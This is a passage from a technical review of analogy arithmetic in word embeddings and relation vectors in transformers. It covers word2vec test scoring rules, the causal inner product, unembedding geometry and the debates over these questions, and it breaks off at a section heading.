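When Linzen allowed any word as an answer, including those in the question, the nearest word to *b* + *a\** − *a* was *b* itself in 93 per cent of cases and *a\** in another 5 per cent, so at most 2 per cent of answers were right. Adding Warsaw − Poland to China, for example, would usually give "China". Linzen points out that a person would also rule out the question words, but when the scoring program does this, a right answer is weaker evidence about how the vectors are arranged.

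*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) repeated the comparison on the Google test with the widely used word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Rogers and colleagues repeated it on BATS with GloVe.

| Questions | Vectors | Correct with question words excluded | Correct with all words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google test | word2vec | 74% | 21% |
| BATS, all relations | GloVe | 26.1% | 6.0% |
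| BATS, word endings (plurals, tenses) | GloVe | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| BATS, facts (capitals, languages, colours) | GloVe | 26.3% | 10.8% |
| BATS, derived words (happy to happiness) | GloVe | 8.2% | 0.3% |

The 21 per cent on the Google test is far above Linzen's maximum of 2 per cent, although both results come from skip-gram vectors and the same questions. The training text and settings evidently matter, so no single figure gives word2vec's accuracy without the rule. But removing the rule cut accuracy by more than half in every row.

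With all words allowed, the right answer was among the three nearest words on 34.0 per cent of BATS questions, only slightly below the 38.8 per cent with the rule in force. For word endings the figure was still 72.2 per cent. So the offset typically brings the answer near the top of the list, but not above the word in the question. LRCos didn't have this problem, scoring 44.7 per cent with every word allowed, about the same as before.

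Sometimes the rule also makes the scores too low, because it forbids correct answers. Rogers and colleagues give the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the answer is again "white". When the two answers in a question were nearly identical, with a cosine above 0.9, accuracy with GloVe was 10 per cent.

The rule has also misled people about social bias in embeddings. A well-known complaint is that word2vec completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" with "homemaker". The program could not have returned "computer programmer", because the rule excludes words in the question. When Nissim and colleagues lifted the rule, it returned "computer programmer", and it returned "doctor" for "man is to doctor as woman is to what?". They stress that embeddings do contain biases, but that analogies are a poor way to find them. Returning a word from the question isn't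 evidence of fairness either, since without the rule the method does that for most questions on any subject.

### Why does the argument come out first?

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) showed in *Analogies minus analogy test* that the offset from *a* to *a\** is about as long as the one from *b* to *b\**, so it would be long enough to reach the answer if it pointed the right way. This rules out Rogers and colleagues' explanation that the failures occur because the offset is small compared with the word vectors and hardly moves *b*. In the Google News vectors, offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. Adding one moves *b* a long way, but towards a region with no words in it, and *b* is still the nearest word to the resulting point.

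With vectors of length 1, they found that *b* beats the right answer whenever

(*a\** − *a*) · (*b\** − *b*) < 1 − cos(*b*, *b\**).

The left side measures how well the borrowed offset matches the one the question needs, and the right side measures how far apart the argument and answer are. Suppose the two offsets are also equally long. The squared length of *b\** − *b* is 2(1 − cos(*b*, *b\**)), so the left side is that amount times the cosine between the offsets, and 1 − cos(*b*, *b\**) cancels from both sides. The answer then scores higher than the argument only if the cosine between the offsets is more than 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. In the Google News vectors, Fournier and colleagues found that cosines between offsets of the same relation were generally positive but small.

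The same thing happens in the four-word example if we add a fourth coordinate that is zero for every word. The offset (0.8, 0, 0, 1.83) has length 2, like the correct offset, but its cosine with the correct offset is only 0.4. The 1.83 doesn't affect the logits because every word is zero in that coordinate. Adding this offset therefore gives the same logits as the short push of 0.8, and Poland stays first.

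Averaging offsets over many pairs doesn't help the answer overtake the argument, because the average has the same inner product with *b\** − *b* as a typical single offset. Averaging does remove the wasted part of the offset, which in a real vocabulary raises the scores of unrelated words. This fits the gain that Mikolov and colleagues got from averaging, which they measured on a test that excluded the argument.

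Adding the offset more than once helps. In the example, two pushes of 0.8 leave Poland at 0.4 and put Warsaw at 1.6. Merullo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-2 Medium. They had to add the offset at several layers to put the answer first, and the gap in logits between argument and answer changed gradually from layer to layer. A push that is too weak when added once but strong enough when repeated would explain both results.

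But repeating a push too many times can select the wrong word. Suppose we add a fifth word to the vocabulary, a typical capital with no ties to either country, at (1.4, 0, 0). With a push of 2 from Poland's state, the typical capital scores 1.4 and Warsaw scores 2. With a push of 4, the typical capital scores 4.2 and Warsaw scores 4. With larger pushes, the typical capital is the answer for every country, because the push outweighs the original state.

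Static embeddings sometimes give such default answers even when the vector isn't added repeatedly. Levy and Goldberg's vectors wrongly returned "higher" 34 times when asked for the comparative of another adjective. Wrong answers that recurred at least ten times for the same relation made up 39 per cent of all errors. Something similar may have happened when GPT-2 Medium gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia, but one case isn't enough to tell.

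### Does the offset encode a relation or only a category?

If the added vector only has to favour capitals, it need not represent "capital of". It could represent "capital city", with the right capital then selected by its closeness to the country. Fournier and colleagues asked which of the two static offsets represent. Countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, so the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction, even from Poland to Beijing. In the four-word example, the offsets Beijing − Poland and Warsaw − China have a cosine of 0.33, although both match a country with the wrong capital.

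Their test therefore compares real pairs with shuffled ones. It computes the cosines between the offsets of a relation's real pairs, reassigns the answers at random, and measures how often a true cosine is higher than a shuffled one. A result of 0.5 means that the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 means that a true cosine is always higher. They found that part of the success on analogy tests may come from categories alone. But they also found that several standard embeddings have a regular direction for true pairs across the relations in BATS, so the flaws in the usual test do not show that the regularity is an illusion.

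The transformer results leave the same question open. Adding the saved vector would produce "Beijing" for China whether the vector stands for "the capital of this" or only for "some capital city", because the state for China already points to Beijing more than to other capitals. A better test would use a relation whose answer has a close rival in the same category. American states come close, since Chicago is much better known than Springfield, the capital of Illinois. The vector from the Poland question did raise state capitals, but Merullo and colleagues do not report whether it also raised the largest cities. Without that comparison, the transfer test is evidence that a constant vector pushes the output towards capitals, but only weak evidence that the vector encodes the relation itself.

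### How the transfer test differs from an analogy test

The transfer test ranks all 50,257 tokens, including the country in the prompt, and the vector succeeds only if the capital ranks first. Its 21.3 per cent success rate for countries therefore doesn't show that it works less well than word2vec's offsets, which score 65 or 75 per cent on the Google test with the input words excluded. Word2vec's results without that exclusion are a fairer comparison, although they cover other relations and don't involve a prompt that makes the input word the obvious next word.

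The failures are also alike. When the vector failed in GPT-2 Medium, the country usually stayed in first place, just as *b* does in a word2vec test that excludes no words. Merullo and colleagues attribute the failures to a weak association between little-known countries and their capitals. That could leave the country on top instead of producing a wrong city if the vector's push is too weak to lift any capital over the country without help from the association. A stronger push would then probably produce wrong capitals for these countries, but more right answers for countries strongly associated with their capitals.

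In one respect, a transformer allows a stronger test than word2vec does. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, point out that a word2vec test "snaps" the constructed vector to the nearest permitted word. This shows that "queen" is nearer than the other candidates, but not how well the constructed point represents "queen". Word2vec has no independent way to read a point that isn't a word. Its output vectors could be applied to the point, but they would predict words likely to appear nearby in text, not the word the point stands for. Tenenbaum and McCoy avoid this problem by applying analogy arithmetic to the weights of whole networks and running the resulting network. Altering a transformer's state allows a similar check, because the model then turns the altered state into probabilities for every token.

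In both word2vec and the transformer, a word's score is the sum of one term that depends on the argument and another, from the added vector, that doesn't. Word2vec ranks words by cosine, which ignores the length of their vectors, whereas in the transformer a token with a long unembedding vector gets logits further from zero. The transformer's score also splits exactly into these two terms only when the vector is added after the last layer. In the transfer test, attention kept running after each insertion, so later layers could react to the added vector.

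The larger difference is the source of the argument's score. In word2vec, the score comes from the closeness between "China" and "Beijing", which was fixed when training ended. A transformer computes its state afresh for each prompt, and earlier layers can add a lot of information to it. In GPT-2 small, for example, an attention head already turns some countries into their capitals. For those countries, a constant vector added by a feedforward layer would finish a choice that attention had largely made, and the match with word2vec would cover only the last step of the computation.

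## Does the geometry of the unembedding matrix explain both?

The vectors that a transformer's last layers add to the residual stream affect the next word only through the unembedding matrix. The rows of that matrix are word vectors, so they also have analogy offsets, such as Warsaw − Poland. These offsets constrain the vector a feedforward layer has to add but don't determine it, so the geometry alone doesn't make relation vectors and analogy offsets coincide. The offsets rule out vectors that point the wrong way but leave a wide choice among the rest, and the vector that changes only the relation is usually not the offset.

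### What a relation vector has to do

Suppose the state *h* ranks the argument *a* above the answer *a\**, as GPT-2 Medium's state ranks "Poland" above "Warsaw" before layer 19. Adding *r* puts the answer ahead if *u*(*a\**) · (*h* + *r*) is larger than *u*(*a*) · (*h* + *r*), which rearranges to

(*u*(*a\**) − *u*(*a*)) · *r* > (*u*(*a*) − *u*(*a\**)) · *h*.

The left side is the inner product of *r* with the offset, and the right side is the argument's existing lead. For one vector to work for a whole relation, the inequality must hold for every pair, each with its own offset and lead. The leads are positive, so *r* must have a positive inner product with every offset, which means the angle between *r* and each offset must be less than 90 degrees.

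A relation vector need not be parallel to any of the offsets. In the four-word vocabulary of Poland, Warsaw, China and Beijing, both offsets were (2, 0, 0), and adding that vector to the state for Poland put Warsaw first. Adding (2, 5, 5) instead works just as well, although its cosine with the offset is only 0.27. The extra (0, 5, 5) has the same inner product with all four words, so it raises every logit by 5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

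The offsets need not be parallel to each other either. If 248 offsets have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other, their sum has an inner product of 1 with each of them. A large enough multiple of the sum therefore satisfies all 248 inequalities, yet its cosine with each offset is 1/√248, or about 0.06. GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 dimensions, more than enough for 248 offsets at right angles. So a vector that works for every pair used to construct it is poor evidence that the offsets are parallel.

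The transfer test is better evidence, because the vector came from a question about Poland and worked for other countries. If the offsets were at right angles, a vector built from some of them would not work for the others. Transfer requires the offsets to share a component, though it could be a small part of each.

The longer *r* is, the smaller its cosine with an offset can be. Dividing the inequality by the lengths of *r* and the offset shows that this cosine must exceed the lead divided by the product of those lengths. The transfer test added six copies of the saved vector, which lowers the necessary cosine to a sixth of what one copy would need, leaving aside what the later layers do with it. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove a general result of this kind. The direction that represents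 a feature and the direction that reads it out can be almost orthogonal, but they must nearly coincide if both vectors have lengths close to 1.

The answer must score higher than every other token, not just the argument. The same inequality applies with each of those tokens in place of *a*, so every country contributes 50,256 inequalities in GPT-2. These exclude some of the very long vectors, such as the ones that made a typical capital the answer for every country. The remaining vectors form a convex region, so the average of any two vectors that work also works. The average offset may lie inside this region, but the inequalities don't guarantee it.

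### The final normalisation

The inequality leaves out a step between the last layer and the readout. Llama 2 divides the state by the root mean square of its entries, σ(*h*), and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If *G* is the diagonal matrix of gains, the logit of token *t* after adding *r* is

*u*(*t*) · *G*(*h* + *r*) / σ(*h* + *r*) = (*Gu*(*t*)) · (*h* + *r*) / σ(*h* + *r*).

The divisor is positive and the same for every token, so the inequality still holds with *Gu*(*t*) in place of *u*(*t*). Unequal gains can change the angle between a relation vector in the residual stream and an offset from the raw unembedding matrix, so anyone comparing the two should multiply the offset by the gains first.

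GPT-2 also subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing, so adding the same number to every entry of the state has no effect. At the end it adds a learned bias, which changes each token's score by a fixed amount specific to that token. A long *r* makes σ larger, which shrinks the contribution of the original state but not that of the bias. If *r* is long enough, the bias could decide between two capitals that the state separates only slightly.

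Normalisation also reduces the model's confidence when a relation vector has extra length that doesn't help the prediction. Without normalisation, (2, 0, 0) and (2, 5, 5) give identical probabilities. With Llama 2's rule and all gains equal to 1, the first vector makes Warsaw about 12 times as likely as Poland, while the second makes it only about 1.6 times as likely, because the longer state has a larger divisor. Warsaw comes first in both cases. Training a model to give confident answers presumably discourages vectors like the second one to some extent, which would favour relation vectors closer to the offsets than the inequality alone requires.

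### Reading a concept and changing it

Of the vectors that would put Warsaw first, one might be special, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives a way to define it. In the paper, a concept is anything about the next word that can vary by itself, such as whether it is male or female, or English or French. A concept has a direction in the unembedding matrix if the offsets of all its pairs, such as queen − king and woman − man, point the same way. The paper's state *h* is taken after normalisation, and the readout multiplies it directly.

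The offset then works as a probe, a vector whose inner product with a state measures something about it. Dividing the formulas for the two probabilities gives

log( p(queen) / p(king) ) = (*u*(queen) − *u*(king)) · *h*.

So the inner product of the state with the offset is exactly the model's log-odds for "queen" over "king".

Changing the concept requires a different vector. Park and colleagues consider pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding the difference between the two states should make female words more likely without affecting the language or the capitalisation. They prove that this difference has a positive inner product with the concept's own offset and a zero inner product with the offset of every causally separable concept, meaning one that can vary independently of the first.

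The inequality already required the positive inner product, but the zeros add a new and severe constraint on *r*. In a space of *d* dimensions, *d* − 1 independent concepts with linearly independent offsets leave only one possible direction for *r*. For capitals, one of the independent concepts is which country the word belongs to. A clean relation vector would have an inner product of zero with *u*(Beijing) − *u*(Warsaw), so it would raise the logits of both capitals by the same amount.

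The right vector for changing a concept depends on the offsets of all the other concepts. It matches the concept's own offset only if the other offsets are perpendicular to that one. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product, *x*ᵀ*My*. They choose the matrix *M* so that the offsets of independent concepts have a product of zero. Multiplying a concept's offset by *M* then gives the direction that changes the concept.

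Finding *M* directly would require thousands of independent concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that knowing whether a word picked at random from the vocabulary is French barely helps predict whether it is female. This narrows *M* to a family of matrices with one free number per dimension. They have no principle for choosing among these, so they use the simplest, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The covariance matrix measures how much the vectors vary along each axis and how their coordinates on different axes vary together.

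### An offset that changes the language

An invented vocabulary of four words in two dimensions shows how much this can matter. Female words differ from male ones by (2, 0), so the male-to-female direction is (1, 0). French words differ from English ones by (4, 2), so the English-to-French direction is (2, 1). The covariance matrix of the four word vectors is [[5, 2], [2, 1]], and its inverse is [[1, −2], [−2, 5]]. Multiplying the male-to-female direction by the inverse gives (1, −2).

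| Word | Unembedding vector | Change in logit from adding (1, 0) | Change in logit from adding (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (−3, −1) | −3 | −1 |
| queen | (−1, −1) | −1 | +1 |
| roi | (1, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| reine | (3, 1) | +3 | +1 |

Adding (1, −2) raises both female words by 1 and lowers both male words by 1. It doesn't affect the choice of language, because its inner product with (2, 1) is zero. But its cosine with the male-to-female offset is only 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees.

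Adding the offset itself raises "queen" relative to "king", but it raises the French words more, because the offset's inner product with itself is 1 and its inner product with the language offset is 2. If the state predicted "king", adding enough of the offset would produce "reine", changing the language as well as the sex. The ordinary cosine between the two offsets is 0.89, so they look like nearly the same concept, although the words vary in sex and language independently.

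If the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions, their covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity. Multiplying an offset by the inverse of that matrix then leaves its direction unchanged, so the offset is the right vector to add. Whether relation vectors should line up with offsets therefore depends partly on how evenly the unembedding vectors are spread across directions.

### Tests on Llama 2

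Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose states have 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts, each represented by 4 to 63 word pairs. The concepts included verb endings, plurals, male to female, common to rare words, four pairs of languages, and country to capital. They took the 15 country-capital pairs from Merullo and colleagues' published list, keeping only names that are single tokens in Llama 2.

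They first checked whether each concept has a direction. They averaged the offsets of all but one of the concept's word pairs, then measured how far the remaining offset pointed along that average, using the causal inner product. For comparison, they did the same with 100,000 random word pairs. The real pairs lined up much better than the random ones for 26 of the 27 concepts, including country to capital. The exception was thing to part, as in bus to seats.

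That is good evidence of a country-to-capital direction in the unembedding matrix, but the test doesn't separate the relation between a country and its own capital from the general difference between countries and capitals. The random word pairs used for comparison seldom consist of a country and a capital, and a mismatched pair such as Austria and Paris would probably have lined up with the average too. Fournier and colleagues used shuffled pairs to try to solve this problem in static embeddings.

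Next they computed the causal inner product between every two concepts. Most were close to zero, except within groups of related concepts, such as the verb endings. They were surprised that the ordinary inner product also made most of the independent concepts nearly orthogonal in Llama 2, but it did worse than the causal inner product on some pairs. Under the ordinary inner product, the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many concepts it should be independent of, and the direction from English to French barely overlapped with French to German or French to Spanish, although all three involve French.

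They also confirmed that an offset can serve as a probe on real text. The French-to-Spanish direction separated states from French and Spanish Wikipedia, but the male-to-female direction did not.

For the last test, they had ChatGPT write 15 openings that Llama 2 was most likely to continue with "king". They multiplied each concept's direction by the inverse covariance and added the result to the state, scaled by at most 0.4. Adding more of the male-to-female vector made "queen" steadily more likely relative to "king", but did not do the same for "King". After "Long live the", "queen" went from fourth place to first. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top word became "woman", with "queen" second. This resembles the overshoot in the country example, where too strong a push produced a typical capital instead of the right one.

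The experiment provides less evidence about capitals. Park and colleagues added the country-to-capital vector to the same openings about kings, to see whether it left "king", "queen" and "King" unaffected. They did not test whether adding it to a state that predicted "Austria" would produce "Vienna", the natural counterpart to the transfer test. They also worked only with the final state, and leave the question of how the causal inner product applies to intermediate layers to future work. They do not report the same interventions with plain offsets, so the results show that the inverse covariance gives a vector that works, but not that it works better than the offset.

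### What the model's predictions leave open

Word vectors and states could look quite different without changing a single prediction. Multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix *A*, and every final state by the inverse of *A*'s transpose, written *A*⁻ᵀ. The two changes cancel in every logit:

(*Au*(*t*)) · (*A*⁻ᵀ*h*) = *u*(*t*) · *h*.

An offset is multiplied by *A* because it is a difference between unembedding vectors, while a relation vector is multiplied by *A*⁻ᵀ because it is added to a state. Their inner product stays the same, but their cosine generally changes.

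The king and queen example can be redrawn in this way. With *A* = [[1, −2], [0, 1]], the four words move to the corners of a square. The male-to-female offset stays at (1, 0), and the vector that changes sex without changing language moves from (1, −2) to (1, 0), so the cosine between them rises from 0.45 to 1. If *A* instead shrinks the second axis to a tenth, that vector becomes (1, −20) and the cosine falls to 0.05. The original and both redrawn versions give exactly the same probabilities. The inner product of the offset and the vector is 1 in all three, and the inequality for *r* depends only on this inner product.

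Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason for ordinary inner products between word vectors to be meaningful. Using their causal inner product amounts to choosing the version in which independent concepts are at right angles, as in the square. In that version, the offset and the vector that changes the concept point the same way.

Word2vec has the same freedom. Its predictions depend only on inner products between input and output vectors, so we could multiply the output vectors by *A* and the input vectors by *A*⁻ᵀ without changing the predictions. Parallelograms among the input vectors would remain parallelograms, because a linear map keeps parallel lines parallel. But the nearest neighbour of *b* + *a\** − *a* by cosine could change, which could change the score on an analogy test.

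*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) examines which linear properties models must share if they predict the same probabilities. Earlier work had shown that two such models differ only by an invertible linear map if they have the same number of dimensions and their states and unembedding differences span the whole space. Marconato and colleagues drop both conditions and find that a linear map still connects the parts of the two models that affect the probabilities. Under suitable conditions, properties like parallel offsets therefore hold in all of these models or in none. For example, if the offset from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the offset from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, the same is true in the others.

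The conditions matter because some parts of a state may not affect the probabilities, like the (0, 5, 5) added to Poland, which raised every logit equally. These parts can distort a parallelogram without changing any prediction. The result is also limited to models with identical predictions, which two separately trained networks never quite have. Still, it shows that a model's predictions can imply that a relation's offsets are parallel to each other, but cannot imply that a relation vector is parallel to those offsets.

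Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain this as a difference in kind between displacements, which one adds to a state, and probes, which one uses to read a state. Both are lists of *d* numbers, so researchers routinely compare them by cosine or use one as the other. But stretching an axis tenfold multiplies a displacement's entry on that axis by ten and divides a probe's entry by ten. They prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into displacements that respects every such change of coordinates is the one that turns every probe into zero. Converting a probe into a displacement in a useful way therefore requires choosing an inner product first.

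In these terms, a relation vector is a displacement. The classic analogy offset is also a displacement, since people add it to other word vectors of the same kind. The offset between two unembedding vectors, however, is a probe on the transformer's state. A relation vector is therefore used like a word2vec offset and not like an unembedding offset, even though a researcher would naturally look in the unembedding matrix for the transformer's word vectors.

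A real transformer has less freedom than the algebra suggests. Its final normalisation divides each state by a measure of that state's length, and a general *A*⁻ᵀ changes the lengths of different states by different factors, so the network could not absorb it exactly. The network can absorb a rotation once the normalisation gains are folded into the neighbouring matrices, but rotations don't change cosines. Yao and colleagues identify a wider freedom inside attention that makes cosines between some of the attention vectors arbitrary, but they note that it doesn't affect the residual stream.

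A cosine between a relation vector and an offset is therefore a definite fact about one trained network. Yao and colleagues accept that someone may care about the particular network they have. But they reply that if the network's predictions don't determine the cosine, it must be similar across several training runs before anyone attributes it to more than one run.

Tied embeddings, as in GPT-2, further restrict the choice of coordinates for the residual stream. A change of coordinates multiplies input embeddings by *A*⁻ᵀ and unembedding vectors by *A*. If the token vectors span the space, the two matrices stay identical only when *A* equals *A*⁻ᵀ, which is true only of rotations and reflections. These preserve angles, so ordinary cosines are well defined even without normalisation.

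Tying the embeddings doesn't make the ordinary inner product the right one for changing a concept. When Park and colleagues repeated their comparison on Gemma-2B, which has tied embeddings, the causal inner product still made independent concepts nearly orthogonal, but the ordinary one no longer reflected the concepts' meanings. Park and colleagues suggest that tying gives the zero point of the space a meaning, because the same vectors also serve as inputs. Adding a constant vector to every unembedding leaves an untied model's predictions unchanged, but in a tied model it also changes the input embeddings. For GPT-2, then, the offset and the relation vector share a well-defined geometry, but there is no reason to expect them to be parallel.

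### Is the orthogonality trivial?

The main evidence for using the inverse covariance is that it makes independent concepts orthogonal. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that it makes almost everything orthogonal. They mainly criticize a later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extends the theory from contrasts such as male and female to categories such as "animal" and "mammal". The extended theory predicts, for example, that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is orthogonal to the vector for "animal".

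Golechha and colleagues reran that paper's code on Gemma-2B with other words. They found the same right angles for joy and sadness, which they expected to point in opposite directions, and for made-up categories of unrelated objects. The right angles appeared even when they replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one.

The first reason they give is that using the inverse covariance is equivalent to whitening the vectors, which rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all of its word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any consistent scheme of categories would pass the test. The second is that although real models have far more tokens than dimensions, random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly orthogonal anyway. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors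 is typically about 0.02.

Park replied to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, an earlier version of the criticism. According to the reply, the critics had plotted joy and sadness without estimating a vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, the cosine between them was 0.22, about ten times what chance would give. The vectors are therefore not orthogonal, but they also lack the negative cosine that the critics expected of opposites. In the critics' account of a later email exchange, Park and colleagues argued that joy and sadness are causally separable, because some contexts should make both more likely.

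Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones. When the researchers paired each category with a random parent category, the right angles disappeared, so high dimension alone does not produce them. When they shuffled the word vectors, the right angles remained, apparently because a category's words also belong to its parent. When they then estimated the two vectors from separate sets of words, the real vectors stayed orthogonal but the shuffled ones did not.

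This answers the strongest version of the objection for hierarchies. It helps less with the 27 concepts in Llama 2, because we would expect most pairs of directions in 4,096 dimensions to be nearly orthogonal anyway. The blocks of related concepts in that experiment are more informative than the values near zero, and the test with kings and queens is more informative than either. The objection affects the evidence that the inverse covariance is the right way to find the vector that changes a concept, but not the log-odds formula or the proof about which vector that is.

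Orthogonality could also be real but come from word co-occurrence rather than from a need for the model to change concepts separately. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors separate the same taxonomies in the same order, first animals from plants, then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They derive this pattern, including the approximate right angles, from how often words occur near each other.

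Researchers still use the causal inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats values near zero as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable, the inference that Golechha and colleagues dispute. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) offers a more practical argument for it. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector into a few recurring features, found no meaningful features in an unembedding matrix without whitening. But whitening could help only because it stops a few high-variance directions from dominating.

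*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) provides evidence on both points. Multiplying an offset by the inverse covariance shrinks its high-variance components and enlarges its low-variance ones, as happened when (1, 0) became (1, −2). If the theory is right, differences between states should therefore lie more in low-variance directions than differences between unembedding vectors do. The paper reports this pattern. In 13 of 17 models, state differences for word pairs leaned further towards low-variance directions than random vectors did. The exceptions were two small Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. In the four models where the paper compares unembedding offsets with random word pairs, the offsets leaned further towards high-variance directions than the random pairs did.

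These state differences are between the states for the words themselves, not the states that predict those words, so they are not quite the vectors in the theory. When Acharya and colleagues used whitening to carry concept vectors from one language to another in each of the 17 models, the real covariance matrix did no better than a fake one with the same variances in random directions. Whitening beat a plain rotation in 50.3 per cent of cases with the real matrix and 51.0 per cent with the fake one.

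## Do the two vectors point in the same direction?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this. Lv and colleagues measured an angle between a feedforward vector and an embedding offset, but only after projecting the feedforward vector onto a plane. No study seems to have swapped one vector for the other and checked whether the model still names the right capital. Existing evidence shows that offsets with a common direction occur in several places inside a transformer, but gives little indication of whether feedforward layers write vectors in those directions.

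A relation vector could match the offsets between a transformer's input embeddings, its unembedding vectors or its hidden states. A hidden state is the residual stream at one position after a given layer, so the hidden state for "Warsaw" depends on the sentence as well as the word. An untied model has separate weights for its input embeddings and unembedding vectors, so each set needs its own test.

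Averaging the offsets for a relation discards the information about which capital belongs to which country. The average of *a\** − *a* over all pairs equals the average capital minus the average country, so it stays the same if we shuffle the capitals among the countries. A high cosine with the average offset would therefore show only that a relation vector points from countries to capitals in general, not that it represents "capital of".

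### Input embeddings

The post *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reports that a linear regression on a language model's input embeddings recovers the number of characters in a token, so one direction runs from short tokens to long ones. The embeddings also strongly represent whether a token begins with a space.

The country-to-capital direction is weaker. The average offset explains 18.58 per cent of the variance in the offsets of new countries, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.43 between the average offset and a new country's offset. Two individual offsets that share only this direction would have a cosine of about 0.43 squared, or 0.19. An offset typically needs a cosine of 0.5 to rank the capital above the country, so analogy arithmetic on these embeddings would usually return the country.

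*Representational Capacity* reports a similar result for king − man + woman on input embeddings. Even with every token containing "king", "woman" or "women" excluded, "queen" was among the 40 nearest tokens but not in first place. A token's closest neighbours are often the same word with a capital letter or a different ending, such as "Cat" and "cats" for "cat", and these variants may push related words down the list.

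A direction in the embeddings may also have little effect on what the model does. A reader commenting on *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* reported removing the token-length direction from pythia-70m, a very small model, and seeing almost no change in its ability to break lines at a constant width. The post's author replied that intervening on this direction in another model strongly affected how well it ended lines after 80 characters.

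Neither source compares its offsets with a feedforward vector. In an untied model, there is little reason to expect a close match, because a late feedforward layer adds to a state that the model soon multiplies by the unembedding matrix, not the input embedding matrix.

### Unembedding vectors

Lv and colleagues report projected cosines of 0.946 for the constant part of the feedforward output in GPT-2 small and 0.361 for the whole output. These cosines do not show how much of each vector lies in the plane of the two words.

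We can estimate the whole output's cosine with the offset from two other figures in the paper. Before projection, the output's cosine was 0.048 with the country's unembedding vector and 0.034 with the capital's. If these averages describe a typical pair, only about 5 per cent of the output's length lies in the plane of the two word vectors, unless they are almost parallel. The output's cosine with the offset is then about 0.361 × 0.05, or 0.02. Two random vectors in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. The output is slightly closer to the country than to the capital, so the positive sign of the 0.361 must come from differences in the lengths of the word vectors or from the averaging.

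A long vector can still change the ranking at such an angle, but most of the layer's output is unrelated to the difference between these two words. The constant part may align better in the full space, but Lv and colleagues report only its cosine after projection.

The projected cosines stay high when the prompts change. Putting the country before the word "capital", as in "Poland's capital is", gave 0.944 instead of 0.946. The chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.816 and 0.864 at the two layers where the original model scored 0.882 and 0.772. For a different relation, from products such as the iPhone to their developers, GPT-2 small scored 0.635. The score for GPT-2 Large is probably too high. The capital first overtakes the country at layer 22 in that model, but Lv and colleagues chose layer 27, partly because the alignment was highest there.

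Unlike some other late layers, the last layer of GPT-2 Medium pushes away from the answer. Its constant part points from the capital towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how common they are, with a projected cosine of 0.976. Lv and colleagues think this keeps the model from being overconfident. The transfer test replaced the outputs of this layer and five others, so some of the test's success may come from removing this push.

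### Hidden states

The plot by Bu and colleagues comes closest to a comparison with hidden states. It shows the hidden states for countries and capitals at layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium in two and three dimensions, with the relation vector along one axis. The capitals lie further along this axis than the countries. But the model has 1,024 dimensions, and vectors that agree in two or three of them can differ greatly in the rest.

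Their theory assumes that the two vectors point in the same direction, so it doesn't test whether they do. In the theory, each argument contains a tenth of the relation vector, its answer contains all of it, and the two words share everything else apart from noise. The offset between them is therefore 0.9 times the relation vector, plus noise.

Hidden states pose another problem, because the offset between two words may depend on their role in the sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, model a hidden state as a sum of bindings. Each binding combines a filler, such as "chef", with a role, such as the object of the sentence. If *f* is the vector for a filler and *r* the vector for its role, the state is

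*h* = *W* vec(Σ *f*ᵢ*r*ᵢᵀ) + *b*,

where vec writes out a matrix as one long vector, and *W* and *b* are a fitted matrix and constant. Replacing *f* with *f′* in role *r* changes the state by *W* vec((*f′* − *f*)*r*ᵀ). The other words cancel out, so the same replacement should produce the same offset in every sentence.

Zhang and McCoy tested this on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". In ModernBERT, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors, the offsets from replacing one subject with another had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 across sentences. Their formula also accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variance in the hidden states of three recent language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B).

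These offsets replace one job with another rather than a country with its capital. But the formula implies that changing "Poland" to "Warsaw" can move the state in different directions depending on the role. Researchers usually take hidden-state offsets just after the model has read a word, whereas a relation vector acts on a state the model is about to use to predict a word. If these count as two roles, the offset and the relation vector could point in different directions even though both represent the change from Poland to Warsaw.

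### Vector arithmetic in Llama 2

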